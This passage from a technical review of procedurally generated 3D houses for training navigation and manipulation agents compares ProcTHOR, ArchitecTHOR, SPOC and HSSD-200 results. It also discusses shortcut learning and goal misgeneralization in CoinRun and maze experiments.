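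*Holodeck* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) kept a fixed library but enlarged it to 51,464 object models, and replaced the hand-written rules with a language model. Given a description such as "apartment for a researcher with a cat", GPT-4 proposes the floor plan, materials and objects, and lists spatial relations, such as the coffee table being in front of the sofa. A search algorithm then tries positions for 30 seconds and keeps the layout that satisfies the most relations without collisions. The search is needed because GPT-4 was bad at geometry. When it wrote coordinates directly, people ranked the resulting rooms no higher than rooms with randomly placed furniture.

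### ArchitecTHOR: test houses from outside the generator

Testing agents in new ProcTHOR houses cannot show whether the agents depend on something that all ProcTHOR houses share. Among existing hand-made scenes, those in AI2-THOR (also known as iTHOR) are single rooms, and those in RoboTHOR are small apartments with little visual variety. Deitke and colleagues therefore had professional artists build ten large houses, called ArchitecTHOR, solely for evaluation, with five for validation and five for testing.

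The work took about 320 hours, or 32 hours per house. At that rate, 10,000 houses would take a single artist more than 150 years of full-time work.

The artists chose ArchitecTHOR's layouts, so an agent cannot score well by learning patterns in ProcTHOR's floor-plan algorithm. The objects are less independent because most come from ProcTHOR's library, though the artists made the countertops, the showers and many of the cabinets specially. ArchitecTHOR uses the same split between training and test object models, so some of its chairs and sofas are new to the agent. On the ladder of tests, it combines new layouts with some new object instances.

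### From 10 houses to 10,000

Deitke and colleagues trained separate ObjectNav agents in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 generated houses until each succeeded in 80% of training episodes. They then tested them, without further training, in ArchitecTHOR, RoboTHOR, iTHOR and HM3D, a collection of 3D scans of real homes. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes, with SPL in brackets.

| Training houses | ArchitecTHOR | RoboTHOR | iTHOR | HM3D scans |
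|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.3 (0.077) | 8.5 (0.040) | 28.7 (0.249) | 1.6 (0.007) |
| 100 | 18.6 (0.102) | 20.9 (0.076) | 42.0 (0.352) | 10.4 (0.050) |
| 1,000 | 17.2 (0.122) | 33.1 (0.157) | 53.0 (0.456) | 4.7 (0.027) |
| 10,000 | 27.0 (0.185) | 44.5 (0.210) | 64.9 (0.554) | 9.7 (0.060) |

All four agents did equally well in training, so training success can't be used to judge which one to trust in a new home. In RoboTHOR and iTHOR, each tenfold increase in training houses added 11 to 13 points. The gains show no sign of levelling off at 10,000 houses, which fits the maze experiments of Cobbe and colleagues.

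The dip on ArchitecTHOR at 1,000 training houses is probably noise. It is only 1.4 points, the test set has five houses, and SPL rose at every step.

These results are strong evidence that ten or a hundred houses are too few for learning to search a home, but weaker evidence about the effect of layouts in particular. Ten houses can contain only a fraction of the asset library, so the agent trained on 100 houses probably also saw many more models of objects such as sofas. Wall and floor materials also varied between houses, although Deitke and colleagues switched off the additional randomisation of object materials. The comparison between 1,000 and 10,000 houses comes closest to isolating the effect of layout, because 1,000 houses probably already include most of the common object models used in training.

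Some of the improvement may also come from longer training. An agent can presumably reach 80% success sooner in ten houses than in 10,000, and Deitke and colleagues do not report how many steps each agent took.

The gains are steadiest on RoboTHOR and iTHOR, which are also the test sets most closely related to the generator. The generator uses statistics from their rooms on which objects belong on which surfaces, and most of its 3D object models come from AI2-THOR.

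### Why the scanned homes look different

In the scanned homes, success rose from 1.6% to 10.4%, fell to 4.7% and recovered to 9.7% as the number of training houses increased. The agent trained on 100 houses did slightly better than the one trained on 10,000. The Allen Institute for AI states on the project's web page that more training houses "consistently" improve zero-shot performance, but the results in the scanned homes do not support that.

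Chance in the choice of test episodes is unlikely to explain the drop at 1,000 houses. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022) used 1,093 episodes in 20 HM3D homes from a 2022 competition. With a test of that size, a fall from 10.4% to 4.7% would be about five times its standard error if the episodes were independent. Episodes in the same home are not independent, which makes the drop less certain, but variation between training runs is a more likely cause. Agents that train by trial and error can turn out quite differently from one run to the next, and two agents with the same training success may differ in a habit that matters a lot in scans, such as declaring too early that they have arrived. Deitke and colleagues report a single value for each number of houses, so only repeated runs could show whether this variation explains the drop.

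The low scores throughout the column need a separate explanation, because even the best agent failed about nine times out of ten. The scans have different lighting and textures from the rendered houses, and many of the homes are large. Some have several floors, while ProcTHOR's houses have only one. Adding more single-storey houses from the same renderer does not reduce these differences.

Further experiments fit this account. The main ProcTHOR agent, which trained for 423 million steps with randomised object materials, beat the 10,000-house agent in the table by 4 to 11 points in the three artist-made test sets, but reached only 9.0% in the scans. A version with a larger network, sharper images and houses of at least four rooms reached 13.2%, though with so many changes at once, the cause of the improvement is unclear. After further training in 80 scanned homes, the main agent reached 53.0%,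 so its design was capable of searching scanned homes but it had lacked experience of them.

It is hard to tell from this fine-tuned score how much the generated houses helped. The fine-tuning lasted about 220 million steps, as long as the ProcTHOR training before it, and Deitke and colleagues do not report results for the same network trained only on scans. The best other entries in the competition had success rates of 52% and 54%.

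Scans are not a perfect substitute for real homes either. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* compared four related policies, and the best and worst in simulation switched ranks in a real home. That comparison used only ten episodes in one home.

### Finding objects and handling them

ProcTHOR's houses also support tasks in which the agent moves objects. The table compares earlier systems with ProcTHOR agents tested zero-shot and after fine-tuning on the benchmark's training scenes. All figures are percentages.

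| Task | Earlier system | ProcTHOR, zero-shot | ProcTHOR, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects, iTHOR | 68.4 | 75.7 | 77.5 |
| Finding objects, RoboTHOR | 47.0 | 55.0 | 65.2 |
| Finding objects, ArchitecTHOR | 18.5 | 31.4 | – |
| Rearranging a room | 7.1 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| Moving an object with an arm | 29.2 | 37.9 | – |
| Picking the object up with the arm | 73.4 | 74.8 | – |

In the arm task, the agent must pick up an object and carry it to another place. It trained in 7,000 generated houses with 58 types of object, then attempted 528 tasks in 20 iTHOR rooms. The earlier system had trained in iTHOR's hand-made rooms.

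Overall success rose by 8.7 points, but the pick-up rate rose by only 1.4, which is within the margin of error for 528 tasks. Nearly all the improvement must have come after the pick-up. The earlier system completed about 40% of the attempts in which it picked up the object, while the ProcTHOR agent completed about 51% of such attempts.

Carrying an object past tables and chairs depends on the layout, and an agent trained in 7,000 houses gets plenty of practice at it. Picking the object up depends more on its shape and on the arm, which vary much less. The task also removes one difficulty of handling unfamiliar objects, because the agent receives the 3D coordinates of its targets and does not have to recognise them. If varied layouts mainly teach movement, we would expect the flat pick-up rate, but it could have other explanations, such as the limits of the small image-processing network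 that both agents used.

In the rearrangement task, the agent must return a room to a target state. Up to five objects are in the wrong place, and one may be open by the wrong amount, such as a drawer that should be closed. Agents trained by imitation in 2,500 generated houses of one or two rooms. Tested zero-shot, they fully restored 3.8% of rooms, about half as many as the earlier system. They corrected 15.6% of the individual changes, compared with 19.0% for the earlier system. Fine-tuning on 4,000 episodes in 80 iTHOR rooms raised the share of changes corrected to 24.5%, but the share of rooms fully restored rose only to 7.4%.

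Training in the generated houses thus seems to have helped prepare agents for rearrangement, but it did not replace practice in the kind of room used for the test. The scores also combine searching, remembering, carrying and opening, so a failure could come from any of these.

Neither experiment shows that an agent learned an interaction rule such as "pull the handle along the arc of the hinge". The arm task involves no hinges, and the rearrangement results include no separate score for objects that open. Deitke and colleagues varied the number of houses only for ObjectNav, so it is unknown whether the pick-up rate would have been lower with 100 houses or higher with 100,000.

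The ObjectNav training cannot fill this gap because it excludes cases where handling something would help. If the only apple in a house is inside the fridge, the program does not make an apple the target, since the agent cannot open the door.

### SPOC: the same number of episodes in more houses

*SPOC* (Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), from the same institute, tested the effect of the number of houses more cleanly. It trained agents to imitate a planner that uses the location of every object to take the shortest path. The agents see only camera images, so they have to learn to search, even though the planner never does. Ehsani and colleagues used ProcTHOR to generate about 190,000 houses, with a much larger library of 41,133 object models in 863 types.

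Both agents trained for 100,000 episodes, one with 1,000 in each of 100 houses and the other with 10 in each of 10,000 houses. In 200 new houses from the same generator, the first agent found its target in 43.5% of attempts and the second in 57.0%. More practice cannot explain this difference, although it might in ProcTHOR's own experiment. With 200 attempts per agent, the 13.5-point difference is nearly three times its standard error, but each figure appears to come from a single training run.

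The second agent did not explore more than the first; it visited 51.5% of the rooms on average, compared with 53.6%. This may be partly because an agent stops looking once it finds its target. But the additional houses may also have mostly taught the agent to recognise its targets, in which case they supplied varied objects as much as varied layouts. A hundred houses can contain only a small part of a library of 41,133 models. To separate the two effects, one could train an agent in 10,000 layouts furnished only with the models from the 100 houses.

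Other results from Ehsani and colleagues suggest that recognition is the main difficulty. When the simulator gave an agent the target's location in the image, success at finding objects rose from 55% to 85%. The choice of pretrained image network mattered more than the hundredfold increase in houses. Success was 19.6% with the network family used by ProcTHOR's main ObjectNav agent and 55.0% with a newer one. Some of an agent's ability to cope with an unfamiliar sofa therefore comes from the photographs used to pretrain its image network, not from the simulated houses.

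### New kinds of buildings and real rooms

Yang and colleagues tested an agent trained in ProcTHOR's 10,000 houses in ten artist-built scenes: two each of offices, daycare centres, music rooms, gyms and arcades. The agent succeeded in 4.1% of attempts, hardly better than the 3.7% of an agent that moved at random. The trained agent had learned to look for 16 types of object, and the new scenes contained 92, including pianos and treadmills.

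They then fine-tuned the agent in 100 generated scenes for each type of place. Average success rose to 17.0% when the scenes had ProcTHOR's arrangement but suitable objects from the larger library, and to 20.4% when Holodeck also arranged the scenes. Most of the improvement came with the new objects and extra training, and only about three points came with the more realistic arrangement. In gyms and arcades, the arrangement made no clear difference. Earlier training in a large number of homes had not prepared the agent for gyms, but fine-tuning in 100 roughly suitable gyms helped considerably.

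ProcTHOR also supplies scenes for work on robots that handle objects, including MolmoSpaces, a later collection used to train robot arms. SPOC gives an early indication of how well training in simulation carries over to real rooms. Ehsani and colleagues ran their agent, which had no real-world training, on a wheeled robot with an arm. In a six-room apartment, it found the target in 50% of attempts, close to its 55% in simulation. A version that used a separate program to detect objects in the camera image found the target in 83%.

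The pick-up results are harder to compare. In simulation, a pick-up succeeds whenever the object is within 6 centimetres of the gripper, so the agent never has to learn how to grasp. On the real robot, a hand-written program did the grasping once the gripper was that close. The gripper got close enough in 67% of attempts without the detector and in 87% with it, but the robot picked up the object in 47% of attempts either way.

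## Wall colours and coins: shortcuts that survive varied layouts

ProcTHOR normally picks wall colours at random, so an agent cannot tell a kitchen from a bedroom by wall colour. In *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024) instead gave all kitchens red walls, all bedrooms green walls and all living rooms blue walls. Their agent learned to look for the colour, even though the floor plans differed. Experiments with the game CoinRun show that agents can learn equally narrow rules from far larger training sets.

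### Red kitchens, green bedrooms, blue living rooms

Hoftijzer and colleagues selected ProcTHOR houses with exactly three rooms and chose three targets for each room. The kitchen targets were a fridge, a kettle and an apple. Every house contained one of each target, always in its assigned room. They used a single 3D model for each type of object, so all fridges looked alike, and removed windows and wall decorations. Room shapes and furniture positions still varied from house to house.

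The agent trained in 20 of these houses. It processes images with CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, and has 500 steps to find the target. Hoftijzer and colleagues tested it in five houses with new layouts, running 1,080 episodes for each set of colour changes. With the training colours, the agent succeeded in 68% of episodes and had an SPL of 0.39. When they repainted only the target's room, success fell to 30% and SPL to 0.13. The paint caused the drop, since the agent, layouts and furniture were the same in both tests.

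The agent had therefore learned a rule that worked in new layouts, and it would have scored reasonably well on a test that changed only the floor plans. The rule was the "red-walled room" rule from the fridge example, which only a change of style can expose.

### Short searches in the wrong room

Once the kitchen is no longer red, the house has no red room, so an agent that looks for red has nothing to follow. Hoftijzer and colleagues call such changes non-deceptive. In other tests they repainted two or all three rooms. Some of these changes, which they call deceptive, gave a wrong room the target room's old colour. If the bedroom is now red, an agent that finds fridges by colour will go there.

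Deceptive changes did the most damage, more than several non-deceptive changes at once. After non-deceptive changes the agent searched for longer, as would be expected if it had no idea where to look, but deceptive changes made episodes shorter and left the agent farther from the target. Hoftijzer and colleagues conjecture that it went straight to the room with the learned colour, searched only there and ended the episode. Unfamiliar paint alone cannot explain the difference, because the non-deceptive houses had unfamiliar paint too.

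In one of their examples, an agent looking for a bed enters a green living room and stops when it sees the sofa. All the beds in its training houses had been the same model, so the agent seems to have relied on the room's colour even more than on the bed's shape.

*Language-Based Augmentation to Mitigate Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation* (2024), a longer version of the study by the same researchers, looks for the shortcut in the image features. They trained a small classifier to name the room from CLIP's features, using 200 images of each room type in its training colour, then tested it on repainted rooms. With furniture in view, the classifier was right 16.8% of the time, about half the rate of random guessing. It labelled 94.2% of green kitchens as bedrooms. When the images showed only walls, floors and ceilings, it chose the room by colour every time and was always wrong. The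 preference for colour therefore doesn't depend on trial-and-error training or on navigation, since a plain classifier trained on the same pairing of rooms and colours also learned it.

### Repainting the features instead of the walls

The obvious remedy is to repaint the training houses, which is easy in ProcTHOR but hard in scans of real homes. Hoftijzer and colleagues instead altered the features that the agent receives from CLIP. CLIP turns both images and text into vectors, and places a picture close to a phrase that describes it. The difference between the vectors for "red wall" and "green wall" should therefore point roughly from green-walled images towards red-walled ones. At each step, the method changes the image vector $I$ to

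$$I' = I + \alpha\,(T_i - T_j)$$

where $T_i$ and $T_j$ are the text vectors for two different wall colours and $\alpha = 50$ sets the size of the shift. Three colours give six possible shifts, and the method picks one at random. A green bedroom may then resemble a red or blue bedroom, which makes colour a poor guide to the room.

This requires an agent that takes in the image as a single vector, which the main agent does not do, so Hoftijzer and colleagues compared two versions of a simpler agent.

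| Agent | Success, training colours (%) | Success, target room repainted (%) | SPL, training colours | SPL, target room repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 68 | 30 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Simpler agent | 45 | 14 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Simpler agent with shifted features | 39 | 30 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The shifts made the simpler agent less dependent on colour, more than doubling its success in repainted houses to 30%. Its success in familiar houses fell by six points, and training took about 2% longer. But the shifts only brought it level with the unmodified main agent, the best already available, which also found its target in 30% of episodes after the repainting.

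The shifts did not remove the preference for colour either. In the classifier experiment, Hoftijzer and colleagues found that the shifts raised accuracy on repainted rooms with furniture from 17% to 50%. Someone also has to know about the coincidence and describe it in words, and $\alpha$ had to be tuned for this particular coincidence.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) applies a related idea to robot arms. It trains a VLA's internal features to predict what will happen next in the task while suppressing information about appearance. On LIBERO-Plus, the resulting policy had the highest average success among policies with the same inputs when cameras, lighting, backgrounds and image noise changed. Those tests leave the objects in place, so they do not show whether the method helps when objects are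 in different positions.

### CoinRun: 100,000 levels and one fixed coin

Hoftijzer and colleagues used only twenty training houses, a limit they acknowledge was deliberate, and introduced the correlation between red walls and kitchens themselves. A larger set might have helped the agent recognise furniture, but training on ten thousand houses with red kitchens would penalise it for relying on colour no more than training on twenty did.

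CoinRun meets both objections. Cobbe and colleagues designed the game with the coin always at the far right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 generated levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

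How often such an agent gets the coin is a poor measure of whether it is seeking the coin, because the coin often lies in its path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that only moved or jumped to the right, with no input from the screen, got it in 55.50%. With so many levels, chance cannot explain the difference, but the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and pits could. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind the agent.

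Even "run to the end" was ambiguous, since the agent might have learned to run right or to run to the final wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through every time, which suggests it had learned to run right.

They also tested colour against shape. Agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line at random places in a maze, then faced a maze with a red line and a yellow gem. The agents went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to it. As with the painted rooms, two features had predicted success equally well in training, and the agents mostly went by colour.

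### How many exceptions are enough?

A few exceptions during training can stop agents from relying on a shortcut. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents were far more likely to go for it, and randomizing more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level could then find them anywhere in it, so that much variety seems to be enough to make running right an unreliable shortcut.

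The shortcut took more variation to remove in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner, then let its position vary within a growing region around that corner. The agents continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions may have no effect. Suppose that a shortcut works perfectly except in a share $\alpha$ of training levels, and that the return in each level lies between 0 and 1. The shortcut can lose at most 1 in each exceptional level and nothing elsewhere, so its average return $V$ satisfies

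$$V(\pi_{\text{best}}) - V(\pi_{\text{shortcut}}) \le \alpha$$

Real training stops short of the best possible policy. If it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best return and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, the trained agent can still rely on the shortcut. If one level in a thousand is an exception, an agent that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.001 of its average return.

The share of levels that had to break the coincidence for training to work in practice depended on the task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used small generated mazes in which a mouse looks for cheese. When the cheese usually lay on a dish, separating the two in about 1% of levels was enough, but when the cheese was usually in a corner, it took about 10%. So the 2% from CoinRun is not a general guide to how many exceptions a house generator should produce.

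They also tested methods that look for levels with high regret, which is the difference between the best achievable return and what the agent actually gets. An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so these methods show it those levels more often. In the corner task, all of these methods worked when 1% of levels were exceptions of this kind, while random sampling failed. The most flexible method worked at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000, but only when it could calculate the best achievable return exactly. With an estimate, it did worse than random sampling in a task with keys and chests. A method that only replays generated levels doesn't help if the generator never produces an exception.

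### Coincidences that make rooms realistic

The rules that keep a house generator's rooms realistic also create coincidences, even when nobody plants colours in them. ProcTHOR, for example, never puts a pen, fork or mug on the floor by itself. Hoftijzer and colleagues point out that an agent could learn to find a pen only on a desk and fail when someone has dropped it in the living room. They did not test this possibility.

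Some of the regularity in generated houses is deliberate. In *ProcTHOR*, Deitke and colleagues argue that if toilets could appear anywhere in a house, search would be much harder and training episodes longer. An agent that looks for toilets in bathrooms has learned something true about homes, but the same kind of learning produces a shortcut when the regularity holds only in the generator, or only in most homes. Making object positions completely random would remove misleading regularities, but also much of what an agent needs to know to search efficiently.

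Commonsense rules about where objects are kept can fail when people have unusual habits. *User-Centric Object Navigation* (2026) tests object search in homes where objects are placed according to a particular user's habits. For example, a user who wanders during phone calls might leave a tea bag on a window sill. Agents that received descriptions of such habits searched better when the placement went against common sense, but they still often failed, partly because several places remained plausible.

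*HetScene* (2026) argues for generators that learn from examples because rule-based ones struggle to reproduce the unusual arrangements found in real interiors. But a learned generator also copies whatever is over-represented in its examples, so the coincidences in its scenes come from those examples instead of from hand-written rules. *Orchestrating Spatial Semantics via a Zone-Graph Paradigm for Intricate Indoor Scene Generation* (2026) warns that its own model may favour Western homes. ProcTHOR has a similar slant, since its ceiling heights are based on those of typical American apartments.

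### A million robot recordings in separate islands

Large collections of real robot data contain unplanned coincidences. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines Open X-Embodiment, which contains over a million episodes that different groups recorded independently. Scenes, camera angles and tasks vary little within each group's data and overlap little between groups, a pattern Xing and colleagues call fragmentation. A policy can therefore infer the group from the camera angle, and the task from the group. When three policies trained on the collection were instructed to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from another group's data.

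To measure the coincidence, let $u$ be something that matters for the task, such as the object's position, and $v$ something that does not, such as the camera viewpoint. Xing and colleagues use the normalised mutual information

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

where $I(u,v)$ is how much one learns about the position from the viewpoint, and the entropy $H$ measures how varied each is. For two equally large datasets that share no positions or viewpoints, this becomes

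$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies of positions and viewpoints within the two datasets. With one position and one viewpoint in each, $C=0$ and the measure is 1, a perfect coincidence. With four equally likely positions and four viewpoints in each, every entropy is 2 bits, so $C=8$ and the measure falls to one third.

In both cases, however, an image's viewpoint still identifies its dataset. This provides exactly one bit of information about the position, however large $C$ becomes. More variety within each dataset makes this bit a smaller share of the total, but only overlap between the datasets can remove it.

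Xing and colleagues tested the idea on LIBERO tasks by pairing one range of viewpoints with one set of object positions and a second range with another set, then swapping the pairings at test time. Policies failed completely when each dataset was uniform and the two differed greatly, and began to succeed as the datasets became more varied or more similar. In another experiment, they raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but used each viewpoint for only one task. Success on the swapped pairings fell to zero because the policy had learned to identify the task from the viewpoint.

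They repeated the test on a real arm with $\pi_0$. In the original demonstrations, each of two camera positions was always paired with one object and its instruction. When they swapped the pairings, the arm succeeded in 20% of trials and often did the task previously paired with the camera position. After they added demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both positions, success rose to 75% and the arm stopped doing the wrong task. Some of that gain could come from having more demonstrations. But generating artificial views of the original demonstrations from the other camera position, with no new robot movements, also raised success to 55%. Breaking the link between camera and task therefore seems to account for much of the improvement.

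Procedural generation can sample the viewpoint, wall colour and task independently, which is difficult in a laboratory with a fixed camera. This advantage is lost if each task gets its own generated scenes. A policy trained on a thousand kitchens for opening fridges and a thousand different ones for washing up could infer the task from the kitchen.

### Finding a shortcut that nobody planted

Xing and colleagues showed that policies trained on Open X-Embodiment take shortcuts, but did not identify which features those policies rely on. Designers of a scene generator can look for such features before training by producing thousands of scenes and counting how often each object appears on each surface, in each room and beside every other object. Any frequency close to 0% or 100% is a possible shortcut, which they can test by reversing the pattern in otherwise identical houses, as Hoftijzer and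 colleagues did with wall colour. Counting will miss features that nobody thinks to list, such as fine patterns in rendered textures.

Another approach traces a policy's failures back to its training demonstrations. *CUPID* (2025) describes a robot that pulls a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lies on top of it. The two movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but each occurred more often with one background colour. In the test the background was always white, which favoured the horizontal pull. CUPID estimates how each demonstration affects the policy's success, and it traced the failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulls against white backgrounds. After the researchers rebalanced the data, the robot succeeded in 84% of trials. A competing method, which trained classifiers to tell failed states from successful ones, wrongly identified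 the stacked book as the cause, when it only accompanied the failures.

To test policies that take instructions, researchers can keep the scene and change the instruction, as in the LIBERO tests. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) adds a control that removes the original training task's objects from the scene. The results indicate that these objects cause the policy to revert to the familiar task. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) applies the same idea to training by pairing one camera image with several instructions. The data may lack a demonstration of a new pairing, so the method uses demonstrations of the required skill from elsewhere in the data.

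An instruction can be a shortcut. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) examines policies in which the wording triggers a familiar movement or location, and the camera image only adjusts how the arm carries it out. In $\pi_{0.5}$ and related models, the attention linked to an object's name follows the object when it moves. In some of the LIBERO-PRO failures on moved objects, the policy may therefore have located the object correctly but still reached for its old place. Policies that ignore instructions are commonly trained to attend to them more, but in this case that could make the policy more likely to reach for the old location.

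## HSSD-200 and SceneBloom: realistic layouts against many layouts

ProcTHOR's agents trained in 10,000 houses, yet they failed about nine times out of ten in scans of real homes. Making the training houses more realistic might help more than adding more of them. In 2023, researchers found that training in 122 homes designed by people prepared an agent for scanned homes better than training in 10,000 ProcTHOR houses. In 2026, researchers tried arranging generated furniture more realistically or adapting the scenes to the agent's weaknesses, but the gains so far are smaller or less certain. All of these experiments concern navigation, so they don't test how agents handle the objects they find.

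### 122 designed homes and 10,000 generated houses

Khanna, Mao and colleagues (2023) released 211 virtual homes in *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)*. Estate agents made most of them as copies of real houses, using Floorplanner, a web tool for interior design. Professional artists modelled the 18,656 objects, usually basing them on particular brands of furniture and appliances.

Khanna and colleagues trained the same ObjectNav agent on several sets of scenes, with three runs per set. The agent receives colour images encoded by a frozen CLIP network, along with its position and heading, and must find a bed, chair, sofa, television, plant or toilet. It learned by trial and error until its success rate stopped rising. The table shows its average success rate, in percent, in scenes it had not trained in. The last two columns are for scans of real buildings, which in Matterport3D (MP3D)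 include some large public and commercial spaces.

| Training scenes | iTHOR | ProcTHOR | HSSD | MP3D scans | HM3D scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTHOR, 64 rooms | 78.1 | 29.8 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| ProcTHOR, 122 houses | – | – | – | 5.5 | 9.3 |
| ProcTHOR, 10,000 houses | 67.0 | 80.7 | 31.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| HSSD, 122 homes | 27.5 | 9.6 | 54.8 | 14.4 | 19.2 |
| HM3D, 145 scans | – | – | – | 30.8 | 48.1 |

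In the HM3D scans, the agent trained on HSSD beat the one trained on 10,000 ProcTHOR houses by 6.6 points, about six standard errors across training runs. It also did better in MP3D, although Khanna and colleagues report its success rate there as 12.6% in one place and 14.4% in others.

Using 10,000 ProcTHOR houses instead of 122 added only 3.2 points in HM3D and 2.8 in MP3D. Khanna and colleagues conclude that the benefits of scale "quickly saturate". ProcTHOR's own experiment on the number of houses also found no steady gain in scans, and the number of environments had little effect on MolmoBot, a robot-arm policy.

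However, comparing 122 ProcTHOR houses with 10,000 probably understates how much extra houses help. Khanna and colleagues chose the 122 to match the sizes of the HSSD homes as closely as possible, so they were much larger than the average ProcTHOR house. If large houses are better practice for large scanned homes, 122 houses picked at random would have done worse, and increasing the number to 10,000 would have appeared to help more. The matching also strengthens the comparison between HSSD and ProcTHOR, because house size can't explain why HSSD led by 19.2% to 9.3% with about the same number of homes.

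### Four measures of realism

To compare the appearance of two sets of images, Khanna and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A pretrained network turns each image into a vector of features. If the vectors of the two sets have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, then

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1-\mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

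Identical distributions score 0 on this measure. Compared with images from HM3D, images from ProcTHOR scored 88.5, images from HSSD scored 65.2, and images from Gibson, another collection of scans, scored 18.4. HSSD therefore closes about a third of the gap between ProcTHOR and real scans. The measure also depends on the renderer, and both synthetic sets used the same simple one.

Image distance does not measure whether objects are in sensible places, so Khanna and colleagues counted how often each pair of 28 common object types stood less than a metre apart. They then ranked the pairs by frequency and compared the rankings. The rank correlation with HM3D was 0.219 for HSSD and 0.083 for ProcTHOR, where 1 would mean the same order, so HSSD is closer but still only weakly correlated.

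The other two measures are the area in which the agent can move and the number of objects.

| Average per scene | ProcTHOR | HSSD | HM3D scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigable area (m²) | 67.4 | 252.2 | 114.4 |
| Objects | 74.7 | 329.7 | 327.5 |
| Types of object | 40.5 | 61.5 | 103.9 |

Khanna and colleagues describe HSSD as closer to real homes in area, because ProcTHOR's houses cluster in a narrow range of small sizes. On average area alone, though, ProcTHOR is closer to HM3D than HSSD is. HSSD's object count matches HM3D's almost exactly, but mostly because its homes are so large. HSSD has only slightly more objects per square metre of navigable area than ProcTHOR (1.3 against 1.1), while HM3D has 2.9.

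### Layout, furniture or appearance?

The experiment supports the claim that agents do better in scans after training in HSSD than after training in ProcTHOR. Because it compares whole datasets, it does not show that realistic layouts are the reason. HSSD also has about twelve times as many object models, so an agent sees many more kinds of sofa in its 122 homes than ProcTHOR's library can supply in 10,000 houses. HSSD's images also look more like scans. To separate these causes, researchers could furnish HSSD's floor plans with ProcTHOR's models, or ProcTHOR's houses with HSSD's models.

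The results may also depend on the type of agent. Khanna and colleagues trained only agents that turn images directly into movements and learn by reinforcement. They acknowledge that agents that build maps or imitate demonstrations could respond differently. An agent with a separate object detector, for example, would depend less on the training scenes to learn what a sofa looks like.

The HSSD agent also did worse than the ProcTHOR agent when each was tested in the other's homes. The agent trained on 10,000 ProcTHOR houses found its target in 31.5% of attempts in HSSD homes, while the HSSD agent succeeded in only 9.6% of attempts in ProcTHOR houses. If both agents had been tested in unfamiliar synthetic homes instead of scans, ProcTHOR would have looked like the better training set. Realism helped the agent in places that resembled its training homes, which is what matters for a household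 robot, but did not prepare it to search every kind of home.

### Familiar furniture in new rooms

ProcTHOR agents succeeded 67.0% of the time in iTHOR, much more often than in HSSD homes or scans. Khanna and colleagues point out that iTHOR and ProcTHOR use the same object models. Part of the difference must come from scene size, since iTHOR scenes are single rooms. But size can't explain why the HSSD agent reached only 27.5% in those rooms.

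In the reverse test, held in ProcTHOR houses, the agent trained only in single iTHOR rooms succeeded in 29.8% of attempts, three times as often as the HSSD agent, which had practised in whole homes. Familiar objects and surfaces seem to have helped more than experience of moving between rooms. However, some ProcTHOR houses have only one room, which favours the iTHOR agent.

This narrows what the earlier zero-shot results show. For ProcTHOR agents, iTHOR and RoboTHOR were mostly tests of new layouts with known assets, the lowest rung of the ladder. The steady gains from more houses are good evidence that agents learned to find familiar object models in unfamiliar rooms, but much weaker evidence about how they would do in a home with different furniture. A zero-shot claim is easier to interpret when it is reported with the share of test objects that also appeared in training.

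### Fine-tuning on scans removes the difference

Khanna and colleagues then trained the agents further in HM3D's training homes. In the test homes, the HSSD agent reached 48.2% and the agent first trained in 10,000 ProcTHOR houses reached 48.3%. Agents first trained in 60 or 122 ProcTHOR houses, or in 60 HSSD homes, ended within half a percentage point of these figures.

An agent trained only on the scans reached 48.1%, a comparison the ProcTHOR experiments lacked. At least for this agent, early practice in synthetic homes added almost nothing to final success once 145 scanned homes were available. It may have made routes slightly shorter, since SPL (on a scale of 100) rose from 22.2 with scans alone to 23.1 with HSSD, but SPL fell to 21.8 with 10,000 ProcTHOR houses.

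The choice between realistic synthetic homes and more numerous ones therefore matters most when there are no suitable scans to train on. Khanna and colleagues argue that the zero-shot result is more relevant to a robot entering a home that nobody has scanned. However, the fine-tuned agents were also tested in homes they had never seen, although they had trained on scans of other homes.

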